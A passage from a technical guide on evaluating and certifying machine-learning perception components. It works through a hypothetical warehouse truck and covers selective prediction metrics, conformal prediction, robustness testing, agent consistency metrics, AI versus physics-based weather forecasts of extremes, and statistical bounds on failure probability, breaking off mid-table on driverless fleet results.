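Certification should not depend on either area. Traub and colleagues intend AUGRC for comparing methods during development, and recommend a fixed threshold for judging a particular application. A policy can have a good area but perform poorly at the coverage a user needs. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes one that is better at coverages of 50–70% but worse at 80%. The area also depends on how it is computed. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that pooling the results of five test runs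 can give an appreciably different AURC from averaging the five values. For the truck, the certificate should specify the threshold, a maximum generalised risk and a minimum coverage, because without the minimum a component could reach zero risk by handing over every case.

### One test for three research fields

Three research fields have tried to find the answers that a system should not trust. Misclassification detection separates a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, usually on inputs like the training data. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs from a different source than the training data. Selective classification, or selective prediction for classifiers, measures the errors left after the classifier abstains. Each field had its own metrics and rarely tested its methods against the others'.

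Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, evaluated these methods, and others that estimate uncertainty, with the same test. They argued that if the purpose is to prevent unnoticed errors, a score should be judged by whether it ranks errors below correct answers. Research on out-of-distribution detection had instead judged scores by whether they identified unusual inputs, regardless of whether the classifier got those inputs wrong. On the truck, a frame needs to be handed over if B misses a worker in an ordinary vest, but not if B correctly warns of a visitor whose purple coat makes them unlike anyone in the training images.

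The study used six image collections, including wildlife photographs, tissue samples and house numbers. The researchers tested the scores on images like the training data, on images corrupted in 15 ways at five intensities, on unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and on entirely new classes. They kept the classifier's design and training fixed as far as the methods allowed, ran the comparison with two kinds of neural network, and used AURC as the metric.

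No published method beat a simple baseline across this range. The baseline is the maximum softmax response, which is the largest class probability the network already outputs. Methods from out-of-distribution detection did best when the new images were very different from the training data, but lost this advantage on smaller changes. One of them measures how far the network's internal features for an image lie from those for the training images. With one kind of network, it beat the baseline on house-number digits missing from the training data, with an AURC of 0.124 against 0.147 (lower is better). On unfamiliar varieties of CIFAR-100 classes, it did worse than the baseline, with 0.158 against 0.070.

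Jaeger and colleagues also found that ordinary rounding can damage a confidence score. When a network's confidence is very high, its software may round many different probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For one network on CIFAR-10, a correct answer outranked an error in 94.9% of pairs with 64-bit numbers, 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 69.3% with 16-bit numbers. The network's listed accuracy was 98.8%. A manufacturer that converts B to run on a small computer in the truck could therefore make its amber light much less useful without seeing any change in accuracy, so the laboratory has to test the confidence scores on the final hardware.

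The study covers only image classification with neural networks, and its rankings inherit the flaws of AURC. Jaeger later co-wrote, with Traub, the paper that proposed replacing AURC. Still, the finding about the baseline has held up reasonably well. According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), careful evaluations have found that elaborate scores rarely outperform simple ones at detecting errors, and no single score was best throughout a benchmark of medical images under changed conditions.

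### Why unfamiliar inputs escape detection

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that low confidence is a poor sign that an input is unfamiliar, because a classifier's uncertainty concerns which known label fits best, not whether any of them fits. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and when dog images were paired with images from the known classes, a distance-based score ranked the dog as less familiar in only 53.7% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, confidence-based scores accepted an average of over 60% of unfamiliar images at thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

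Adding a class for "anything else" to catch unfamiliar inputs worked only when the training examples for that class resembled the inputs that came later. Training a network to give low confidence on a collection of outliers improved detection in most tests, but reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered images that the network should still have recognised.

The problem extends beyond photographs to time series. In *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026), which includes fault diagnosis from sensor series, classifier confidence scored 0.528 at detecting a change in operating conditions, where 0.5 is chance. A score based on distance from known patterns reached 0.666, which is better but still weak.

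*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes using two scores with separate thresholds, one for unfamiliar inputs and one for likely errors. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, the best second score reduced AURC from 0.368 to 0.313 when the unfamiliar images were very different, but only from 0.203 to 0.196 when they were similar. These figures are optimistic because the metric is calculated with the best pair of thresholds for the test data at each coverage, so adding a score can never make the result worse. When the researchers instead set the thresholds in advance on other images, the two scores together reached an F1 of 26.0 out of 100, compared with 24.9 for the better single score. Choosing the thresholds on the test data would have given 31.9.

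The truck's amber light therefore cannot be relied on to come on for a worker lying on the floor. If no training image showed a person lying down, B may classify the figure as a sack and report an empty path with a confidence of 0.99. The laboratory can stage that scene and others outside the operating domain, with the truck at its final settings, and count how often it gives neither a warning nor an amber light. The result applies only to the kinds of scene staged, and a supplier's claim to detect "unknown inputs" in general has little support.

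### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns almost any score into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as requiring no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data, which makes it attractive for comparing model families. With a 5% error target, the simplest version works as follows:

1. The supplier freezes the component and collects 999 labelled calibration cases that played no part in training.
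2. For each case it computes how badly the true label fits the component's output, for example as 1 minus the probability given to that label.
3. It sorts the 999 scores and takes the 950th smallest as the limit, because (999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950.
4. For a new case, the component outputs every label whose score is no higher than the limit.

If the limit is 0.7 (an invented value), the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A frame with a 95% chance of a person gets the single label "person". A frame with a 60% chance of a person gets both "person" and "empty", and the truck can hand that frame over.

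The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with a probability of at least 95% if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. If there are no ties, the new case's score is then equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 950 in 1,000 chance of being among the lowest 950. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the component works or whether its probabilities are calibrated.

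The 5% is an average over all cases, so it can hide a dangerously high error rate in a subgroup. In a hypothetical example, 900 of 1,000 people are standing and 100 are crouching, and the set leaves out the true label for 2% of the standing people and 32% of the crouching people. That makes 18 + 32 = 50 errors, or 5%. If only 5% of frames show people, a component could meet the target by always answering "empty". The supplier can prevent this by calibrating on 999 frames that all show a person, and can do the same for crouching people if it identifies them as a group beforehand. But no method can guarantee the target coverage for every possible input. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that such conditional coverage is impossible for an arbitrary continuous distribution.

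The guarantee also doesn't limit selective risk, the error rate among the answers the truck acts on. If 20% of frames get both labels, those sets always include the correct one, so all the errors fall in the other 80%, where the error rate can be 5/80, or 6.25%. A manufacturer that wants to limit selective risk needs a different procedure, such as the one in *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which takes a target risk and a confidence level and returns a threshold for accepting answers.

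After a shift, exchangeability no longer holds. If the supplier calibrates B in bright halls and the truck moves to a dim one, the new scores may be systematically higher, and far more than 5% could exceed the limit. Neighbouring video frames cause a similar problem, since 999 frames from one recording provide little information about the next warehouse. A target of one error in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration cases, and with fewer the rule has to include every label.

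### A component with no confidence score

These measures are not specific to neural networks, but they do need a score. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) draws risk-coverage curves for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses them for answers about scientific texts. Candidate A has no score, so its curve is a single point, the error rate at 100% coverage.

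An assessor could extend the point to a curve by handing over A's cases at random. The selective risk would then stay at A's overall error rate on average, whatever the coverage, and Traub and colleagues show that AUGRC would be half the error rate. This curve is a fair baseline for judging whether another component's score is informative. Reporting it as A's own result would be misleading, because nobody would operate a truck by handing over cases at random. Conformal prediction doesn't help either. The rule always returns A's own answer if A is wrong on no more than 49 of the 999 calibration cases, and always returns both labels otherwise.

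A's supplier could add a score without examining A's internals, by running A on altered copies of each input. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses disagreement between a classifier's outputs on altered copies of an image as one sign of a likely error. If A warned on 14 of 20 slightly altered copies of a frame, the supplier could treat the frame as doubtful. The extra runs would make A slower.

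As it stands, A fails any specification that requires an amber light for doubtful frames. If the specification allows a handover but doesn't require one, the assessor should report A's single operating point and compare it with each alternative at the threshold that alternative will use.

The comparison requires weighing handovers against errors. Suppose A makes 40 errors in 1,000 approaches and hands over none, while version X makes 20 errors and hands over 100 (invented counts). If all errors are equally serious, X is better as long as a handover is less than a fifth as harmful as an error, because X uses 100 handovers to prevent 20 errors. The harm of a handover has to include the driver's mistakes on the approaches that X hands over, which are likely to be harder than average.

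## Robustness and coverage of the operating domain

A miss rate depends on the mixture of scenes in the test. If only 2% of the people in the hypothetical truck's test scenes are crouching, a component can miss all of them and still find 98% of people. An assessor therefore also needs to measure robustness, which is how well a component keeps its performance as its inputs change.

### Four kinds of difficult input

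The table separates four conditions that call for different tests, with an invented example of each.

| Input | Example for the truck | What a test can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the operating domain but rare | A worker crouching in a dim corner | The miss rate in such scenes, if the laboratory stages enough of them | How often they occur in use |
| Near the edge of the domain | The dimmest light the manufacturer permits | Where performance starts to fall | Edges that depend on several conditions at once |
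| Altered on purpose | A jacket with a pattern designed to hide its wearer from the camera | That a particular attack works | Whether a better attack exists |
| Unforeseen | A worker on the floor, before anyone has thought of it | The response to surprises that testers invent | The response to all other surprises |

The laboratory should test on both sides of an edge. It can dim the lights in steps to below the declared limit and record the miss rate at each step. Suppose the limit is 100 lux and B misses 3% of people at that level (invented figures). A miss rate of 4% at 90 lux would leave the manufacturer some margin, but if the rate were 40%, one broken lamp could make the truck dangerous.

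Results for deliberate alterations depend on how hard the testers search for ones that cause errors. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, attacked image classifiers with a combination of four programs and allowed each colour value to change by at most 3 on a scale of 255. Many such programs calculate which pixel changes would most affect a network's score. They work on candidate B but may fail against A's fixed thresholds, so A could look more robust only because these attacks don't suit it. One of the four uses random search and needs only the component's outputs, so an assessor can run it on A, B and C, and still use the stronger attacks on B to look for faults.

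### How to count coverage

The grid of conditions that suppliers can use to check their training data can also guide testing, but it grows quickly. Ten conditions, such as light or floor surface, with four possible values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute per scene, a laboratory working day and night would need about two years to stage them all.

A common compromise is pairwise testing, which covers every pair of values instead of every full combination. It assumes that most failures depend on only one or two conditions. With four values each, any two conditions have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, so the laboratory needs at least 16 tests. Sixteen are enough for up to five conditions, but ten conditions require a few dozen in practice.

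Pairwise testing omits many combinations of three conditions. Ten conditions form 120 groups of three, and each group has 64 combinations of values, for a total of 7,680. Each test covers 120 of these, so 30 tests cover at most 3,600, less than half. The laboratory might test crouching workers in dim light, crouching workers in dark jackets, and dark jackets in dim light, but never a crouching worker in a dark jacket in dim light. If experts suspect that a combination like this is dangerous, they should add it to the tests by hand.

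One test per pair also reveals little about the error rate. If B misses 10% of crouching workers in dim light, it will pass a single test of that pair nine times out of ten.

### What the MLEAP project found

In its guidance, EASA asks applicants to show that their data are complete and representative, meaning roughly that the data cover the whole operating domain and resemble the inputs the component will receive there. In the two-year MLEAP project, Airbus Protect, the French measurement institute LNE and the company Numalis looked for practical ways to do this. EASA's *MLEAP Final report* (2024) gives their opinions, not EASA's official position.

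The engineers identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. They tried methods of assessing both on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation uses: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. No method isolated the effect of even a few factors, and all needed the expert interpretation that EASA's guidance expects.

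The usefulness of the methods also depended on the data type. The engineers got helpful results for images and tables, but not for speech. This is a practical reason to put advice on data coverage in chapters organised by data type.

They recommend using the description of the operating domain to decide which data to collect before training, and the trained model's errors to find what is still missing. For the truck, B might do badly on people behind wire mesh, a condition nobody had listed. The supplier could then add mesh to the domain description and collect more images of it.

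The consortium, like EASA, found that engineers can usually verify robustness properties only locally. It compared statistical tests, formal proofs, and empirical methods such as field trials and expert judgement. It recommends combining them, because proofs give stronger guarantees over small regions while statistical tests can sample more widely. It has less confidence in the empirical methods and suggests them for less critical uses. The consortium assessed in advance which methods suit which properties, so its table reflects the engineers' judgement more than measured results.

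The consortium also questions what "95% accuracy" means if nobody knows how the other 5% of cases are distributed.

### Worst groups and losses under shift

Worst-group performance exposes concentrated errors. The assessor divides the cases into groups, calculates the metric for each, and reports the worst result:

worst-group recall = the lowest value of H_g / (H_g + M_g) over all groups g

Here H_g and M_g are the hits and misses in group g. In an invented test with 1,000 people, B misses 40, or 4%.

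| Group | People | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Crouching | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| Half hidden | 20 | 10 | 50% |

The worst-group recall is 50%, although B finds 96% of people overall.

Testing small groups can make a component look worse than it is. Suppose the true miss rate is 5% in each of 20 groups, and the laboratory tests 50 people per group. The chance that at least one group shows a miss rate of 12% or more is then slightly better than even. The certifying body should therefore define the groups before the test and require enough cases in each. Defining them in advance also prevents a supplier from hiding a weak group by merging it with a strong one.

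Corso and colleagues measure the loss under a distribution shift by dividing performance on the changed data by performance on data like the training data. A ratio of 1 means no loss. The ratio is useful for seeing how a change affects one component, but it can mislead a buyer. Suppose two systems detect people, and in a dusty hall A's recall falls from 80% to 78% and B's from 98% to 94% (invented figures). A has the better ratio, 0.975 against 0.96, yet it misses 22% of people in the dust and B misses only 6%. B's ratio is also close to 1 even though its misses have tripled. A certificate should therefore set a limit on the miss rate in the dusty hall itself.

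### Measuring the response to novelty

When something new appears during operation, a component may notice it, and the larger system may then respond. Three measures describe this:

- **Detection delay** is the number of cases between the change and the first alarm after it.
- **The false alarm rate** is the share of test runs without a change in which the component nevertheless reports one.
- **Performance after the change** is the result on the original task once the novelty has appeared, usually compared with the result before it.

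Suppose a warehouse issues long rain capes to its staff after approach 500, and the component first reports something unfamiliar at approach 530. The detection delay is 30 approaches, during which the truck relied on outputs that might have been wrong. A component that raised the alarm constantly would have no delay, so the delay is meaningful only alongside the false alarm rate. The laboratory must also report the runs in which the alarm never came, because averaging the delay over successful detections only can make a component that misses most novelties appear quick.

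In its SAIL-ON programme, which began in 2019, the US defence research agency DARPA tried to measure how different kinds of agent respond to novelty. Some teams devised the novelties and others built the agents, so that the builders could not prepare for a particular change. The three measures suit such comparisons because they use only an agent's alarms and results, whether the agent learns from examples or plans with written rules.

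A certifying body could copy the separation of teams by asking people who have never worked with the supplier to invent surprises for the truck, and keeping those surprises secret until the test. The results would still apply only to the kinds of surprises those people thought of. Since most components stop learning before certification, performance after a surprise would depend largely on how the rest of the truck responds, for instance whether it slows to walking pace after an alarm.

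### Do the properties go together?

Assessors could save a lot of work if components that did well on one measure of robustness usually did well on the others. In 2023, Corso and colleagues examined whether this was the case with more than 500 neural networks. The networks identified animal species in photographs from automatic cameras, classified land use in satellite images, or looked for cancer in images of tissue. The researchers tested them on data from other cameras, later years or another hospital, and added a mild artificial corruption.

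The researchers scored networks from 0 to 1 on five properties: accuracy on ordinary data, performance kept under shift, performance kept under attack, calibration, and detection of unfamiliar inputs. After they removed the average differences between groups of training methods, one property accounted for less than 20% of the variation in the other for most pairs. The clearest exception was that networks that kept more of their performance under shift also tended to be better calibrated.

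Robustness to one shift was also a weak predictor of robustness to another, so a laboratory that has tested the truck in fog should not assume it knows how dust will affect it.

Some training methods improved several properties together. Combining the outputs of several networks raised the average of the five scores by about 0.12, and starting from large pre-trained networks raised it by about 0.08. Methods designed to make a network perform evenly across known groups were intended to improve robustness to shift, but they did not do so consistently.

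The study covers only neural-network image classifiers, and its ranking of techniques is now mainly of historical interest. Its test of unfamiliar inputs was also quite easy. For example, the wildlife networks had to flag tissue slides, satellite images and random noise, which differ from wildlife photographs far more than a worker in a rain cape differs from one in a vest.

### Consistency over repeated runs

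A frozen network on fixed hardware should normally give the same answer each time it receives the same image. AI agents built on language models often don't. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore add consistency to the properties worth measuring. They define twelve metrics in four groups:

- **Consistency** covers whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks each time, takes similar actions in a similar order, and uses similar resources.
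- **Robustness** covers failures of its tools, changes in data formats, and rewording of the instructions.
- **Predictability** covers how well its stated confidence matches and separates its successes and failures.
- **Safety** covers how often it breaks set rules and how serious the consequences are.

If an agent succeeds in a share p_t of its attempts at task t, its outcome consistency over T tasks is

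C = (1/T) · Σ (2p_t − 1)²

Two agents can each succeed in 60% of attempts but have very different values of C. If one always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its C is 1. If the other succeeds in three out of five attempts at every task, its C is 0.04. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but can never rely on the second. An agent that fails every time also has a C of 1, so the metric is useful only alongside a success rate.

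The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks involving web browsing and files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each instruction five ways and made tools fail with 20% probability.

Reliability improved much less than accuracy over the period. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the general ones. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. Calibration improved, and the newest models broke fewer rules.

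These results come from two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. Other agents might have different profiles. The published version corrects a mistake in how the preprint calculated outcome consistency, so figures quoted from the preprint may be wrong.

Current agents are far from capable enough for reliability to follow automatically, though Rabanser and colleagues accept that it would for an agent that never fails. For the truck, the measure matters if a supplier offers a general-purpose model. The laboratory should then test the model on each recorded approach several times, since a model that detects the same worker in only three runs out of five might happen to detect them in a single test.

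### Should several properties become one score?

Both studies combine their measurements into an overall score. Corso and colleagues average their five properties with equal weights, though they say the application should determine the weights. Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average.

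The same argument applies to the other properties when people's safety depends on them. In an invented example, one component scores 0.8 on all five properties, and another scores 0.95 on four and 0.2 on performance under shift. Both average 0.8, but the second may be useless in a new warehouse.

Suppliers can also raise an average by improving whichever property is easiest. In the 2023 study, temperature scaling raised the overall score by improving calibration, without changing any of the networks' answers.

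An overall score can help researchers see whether a technique is broadly promising, but a certifying body should set a separate limit for each property that matters for the intended use. The weak correlations between properties strengthen the case for separate limits, because a good result on one is poor evidence about the rest.

### A comparison across families: forecasting extreme weather

In weather forecasting, very different kinds of model perform the same task. Conventional models calculate the future state of the atmosphere from the laws of physics, while learned models infer it from decades of past weather. Both receive a description of the current weather and predict values such as temperature and wind speed on a grid, so researchers can use the same error measures for both.

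Learned weather models often have lower average errors than physics-based ones. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three learned models with HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on forecasts for 2022. HRES was marginally better one day ahead, but at longer range the learned model Aurora gave the most accurate temperature forecasts, followed by GraphCast.

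Averages contain few extremes, however, and there is good reason to suspect that learned models will do worse on them. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested learned and physics-based models on values beyond any in the records for 1979 to 2017. HRES, a physics-based model, did better than the learned models. According to Physics World, the study's data for 2020 alone included 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang explains that the learned models behave as if they had a ceiling near the extremes in their training data. The laws of physics impose no such ceiling on a conventional model.

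In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun and colleagues removed the strongest storms from a learned model's training data and found that it could not accurately forecast storms of the highest category. Slides from a 2026 presentation by Zhang and colleagues cite research in which learned models predicted cyclones' paths better than HRES, but predicted their strength less accurately than physics-based forecasts. An overall cyclone score could therefore favour either family, depending on how it weighted path and strength.

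Engelke, one of Zhang's co-authors, concluded in a KIT press release (2026) that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable". Later in 2026, a comparison that Zhang co-wrote with Biegert weakened that conclusion by finding that the models' ranking depended on the error measure.

The 2025 study measured errors only where a record occurred. This measure ignores false alarms, so it favours a model that predicts records too often. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. Biegert and colleagues reproduced HRES's advantage with this measure, but they also counted false alarms. The table converts their rates for heat into counts per 1,000 records, where one record is a value at one grid point and time.

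| Model | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast (learned) | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora (learned) | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather (learned) | 816 | 182 |

HRES misses 263 fewer records than Aurora but raises 878 more false alarms. On these counts, HRES is the better choice if a missed record is worse than about 3.3 false alarms, which may well be true for a dangerous heatwave. Another measure in the study penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, and the learned models generally score better on it at longer range. Neither measure explicitly accounts for how much harm each kind of error does to the user.

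The researchers also found that the forecasts contained roughly equal information about extremes. Most of the difference came from calibration, and Aurora and GraphCast predicted records too rarely. A weather service might therefore reduce Aurora's misses by issuing a warning whenever the model's forecast comes close to a record, though this would also cause more false alarms. A fair comparison would then measure misses at the same false alarm rate, as NIST's face recognition tests do.

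Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, raise the separate objection that comparing HRES with learned models that predict an average mistakes a difference in the kind of forecast for a difference in quality. Developers often train learned models to minimise squared error, which leads the models to predict the average of the possible outcomes. HRES predicts one possible outcome, which can be much more extreme.

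Wessel and colleagues compared how two learned models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, and ECMWF's ensemble of physics-based simulations forecast the range of possible heat over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of record temperatures were above every simulation in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

A standard statistical correction reduced the ensemble's figure to 9–16%, so a large part of the gap on this measure did not come from the difference between physics-based and learned models. But the correction didn't close the gap on a proper scoring rule for whether a record would occur. Three days ahead, the corrected ensemble improved on the uncorrected one by 14%, compared with 24% for WeatherNext 2 and 21% for WeatherGen.

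For heat over land, the evidence now favours these newer learned models, but it comes from a single year. Wessel and colleagues didn't test wind or cyclone strength, so the question remains open for those. Records also don't always lie outside the training data. Aurora and GraphCast were both trained partly on data from after 2017, which may include days hotter than the records used in the test.

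A test based on averages alone would have missed the weakness that Zhang and colleagues found in the earlier learned models. They looked for it because they understood how models trained on past data might fail. But they measured it only in cases where a record extreme had occurred, so their results don't measure how many false alarms HRES raised to catch more of those records.

The truck's assessors can avoid both problems. They can use what they know about each model family to choose scenes that could make it fail: people whose outlines don't fit A's rules, such as someone carrying a wide box; clothing and postures absent from B's training images; and sloping floors that could upset C's distance estimates. The laboratory should test all three candidates on all of these scenes, and on footage of the same boxes, clothes and slopes with nobody in the path. Without that footage, a component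 that warns about every wide box would appear to detect the people carrying them.

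## From test results to a probability of failure

Testers can find faults by choosing scenes where they expect trouble, but they can't tell from those scenes how often a component will fail in use. To learn that, they have to draw test cases from the operational profile, the probabilities with which different inputs occur in use. They can then estimate the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the component fails on one randomly drawn occasion of use. For the hypothetical truck, a demand is one approach with a person in the path, and a failure is a warning that comes too late or not at all.

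### The zero-failure bound

A good component may pass its whole test without a failure, but that doesn't make its failure probability zero. If the probability is p and the demands are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When this chance is small, a component as bad as p would probably have failed at least once. The laboratory can therefore claim, with confidence 1 − a, that the failure probability is below p if

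(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a

Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(a) / p

For 95% confidence, a is 0.05 and −ln(a) is almost exactly 3, so the laboratory needs about 3/p demands without a failure.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 demands | about 3,000 demands |
| Fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands | about 30,000 demands |
| Fewer than 1 failure in a million demands | about 3 million demands |
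| Fewer than 1 failure in a billion hours | about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

The 95% means that a component with a failure probability of p or more would pass the test at most one time in 20, not that there is a 95% chance the component is good enough.

A component that meets the limit can still fail the test. With a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, a component that fails half as often as permitted has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 demands without a failure. One that fails a tenth as often as permitted has a 74% chance. The certifying body can make the test less harsh by deciding in advance to permit one failure, which raises the number of demands required to about 47,400. The component that fails a tenth as often as permitted would then have a 92% chance of passing.

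Like the miss rate, the bound is family-neutral, so the calculation is the same for candidates A, B and C.

### What breaks the calculation

In an invented example, B makes no errors in 30,000 video frames from only 1,000 encounters with people. Because neighbouring frames are not independent, the test counts as closer to 1,000 independent demands than 30,000, and the upper bound on B's probability of failure is about 0.3% rather than 0.01%.

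Statisticians often approximate the effective number of cases as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between failures within one encounter. If ρ were 0.1, the 30,000 frames would be worth about 7,700 independent ones. But a test without failures provides no data for estimating ρ, so the cautious choice is to count encounters.

Encounters can also depend on each other. If all 1,000 took place in five warehouses, and B's failures depend on something that stays the same within a warehouse, such as a glossy floor, the laboratory has tested closer to five independent cases than 1,000. Five successes only show that the probability of failure is below about 45%. The right bound is probably well between 0.3% and 45%, but the laboratory would learn more by adding warehouses than by recording more encounters in the same five.

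If the supplier fixes the component during the test, testing has to start again from zero. Suppose B misses someone on demand 20,000, the supplier retrains it, and the new version passes the remaining 10,000 demands. The laboratory can't report one failure in 30,000, because the first 20,000 demands tested the old version. The new test needs new scenes if the supplier used the old ones to retrain B.

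Repeated attempts also weaken the confidence level. If ten successive versions all have a failure probability exactly at the limit, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The certifying body should therefore ask for the results of every attempt.

A wrong operational profile can invalidate a test even if its cases are independent. In an invented example, B misses one crouching person in 1,000 and one standing person in 100,000. If 2% of the people in the test are crouching, B's overall failure probability is about 3 in 100,000, below the limit of 10 in 100,000. At a site where 20% of people crouch to pick goods from low shelves, it is about 21 in 100,000, more than twice the limit.

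The bound also covers only the failures that somebody notices. If the reference labels reveal only half of B's misses, 30,000 apparent successes support a bound of 1 in 5,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

### The limit results of 1993

Software engineers faced these numbers long before learned components became common. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour flight. This implies a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

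Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also explain why a small failure rate per input can be misleading. A flight control program that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs in 10 hours. To meet the one-in-a-billion target for the flight, its failure probability per input has to be below about 3 in 10¹⁵. The same conversion matters at much lower levels of reliability. At 25 frames a second, the truck's camera delivers 90,000 frames an hour, so a false alarm in one frame out of 10,000 would mean nine frames with false alarms every hour.

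Reliability growth models statistically predict the failure rate of a program's latest version from the falling failure rate of successive versions as engineers remove faults. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to an experiment in which the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. According to the fitted line, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolation is even harder to justify for a neural network, because retraining it to correct one error can change its answers to any other input.

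Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. With one input a month, it falls to 16 days. They set these cases aside because such systems rarely count as real-time. The truck's component partly fits this exception, since encounters are much rarer than frames and a laboratory can replay recordings quickly. But three million replays are useful only if they come from three million different encounters with reliable labels. For learned components, collecting such data is usually harder than finding the computing time.

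Another idea is to run two different components and give the warning if either one detects a person. If A and B each miss one person in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person only once in a million approaches. Using different model families seems to make independence more likely, but both components may still miss people in the same conditions. Suppose each makes all its misses in the dim 10% of approaches, where it misses one person in 100. Even if their misses are independent within that 10%, both will fail in 1 in 100,000 approaches overall, ten times as often as if their misses were independent across all approaches. Butler and Finelli object that experiments can't establish independence at very high levels of reliability, and that experiments with separately written programs give reason to doubt independence.

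Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also concluded that the reliability anyone can demonstrate is limited. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding level, but also says that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

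These results rule out relying on statistical testing alone only when the target is extremely strict. Bishop (2013), in *Does software have to be ultra reliable in safety critical systems?*, argues that engineers can make stronger claims by taking account of protection outside the software. If the truck has a speed limit and an attentive driver, for example, its manufacturer may need to show only that the component misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000. The certifying body would have to derive that target from the risk of the whole truck and check in trials that drivers stay attentive.

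### How far a driverless car would have to drive

The best-known application of the zero-failure bound to AI comes from Kalra and Paddock, whose report *Driving to Safety* (2016) for the RAND Corporation asked how many miles of test driving would show that autonomous vehicles are reliable. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their inputs. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so at 95% confidence a fleet would need

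3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. According to GlobalSpec, Paddock said at the time that the most autonomous miles any developer had logged was about 1.3 million.

If nobody died in those 275 million miles, they would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles. They conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

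Measuring the rate of a more frequent event takes fewer miles of driving. In a mailing-list discussion of the report, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes, for which about one million miles would be enough. He reasoned that driverless cars would still have seat belts and airbags, which keep many crashes from becoming fatal. The suggestion assumes that driverless cars would have the same proportion of fatal crashes as human drivers. A crash count would understate the danger of a car that avoided most minor collisions but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian at full speed.

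### What driverless fleets have shown since

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now driven nearly the distance in that calculation. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
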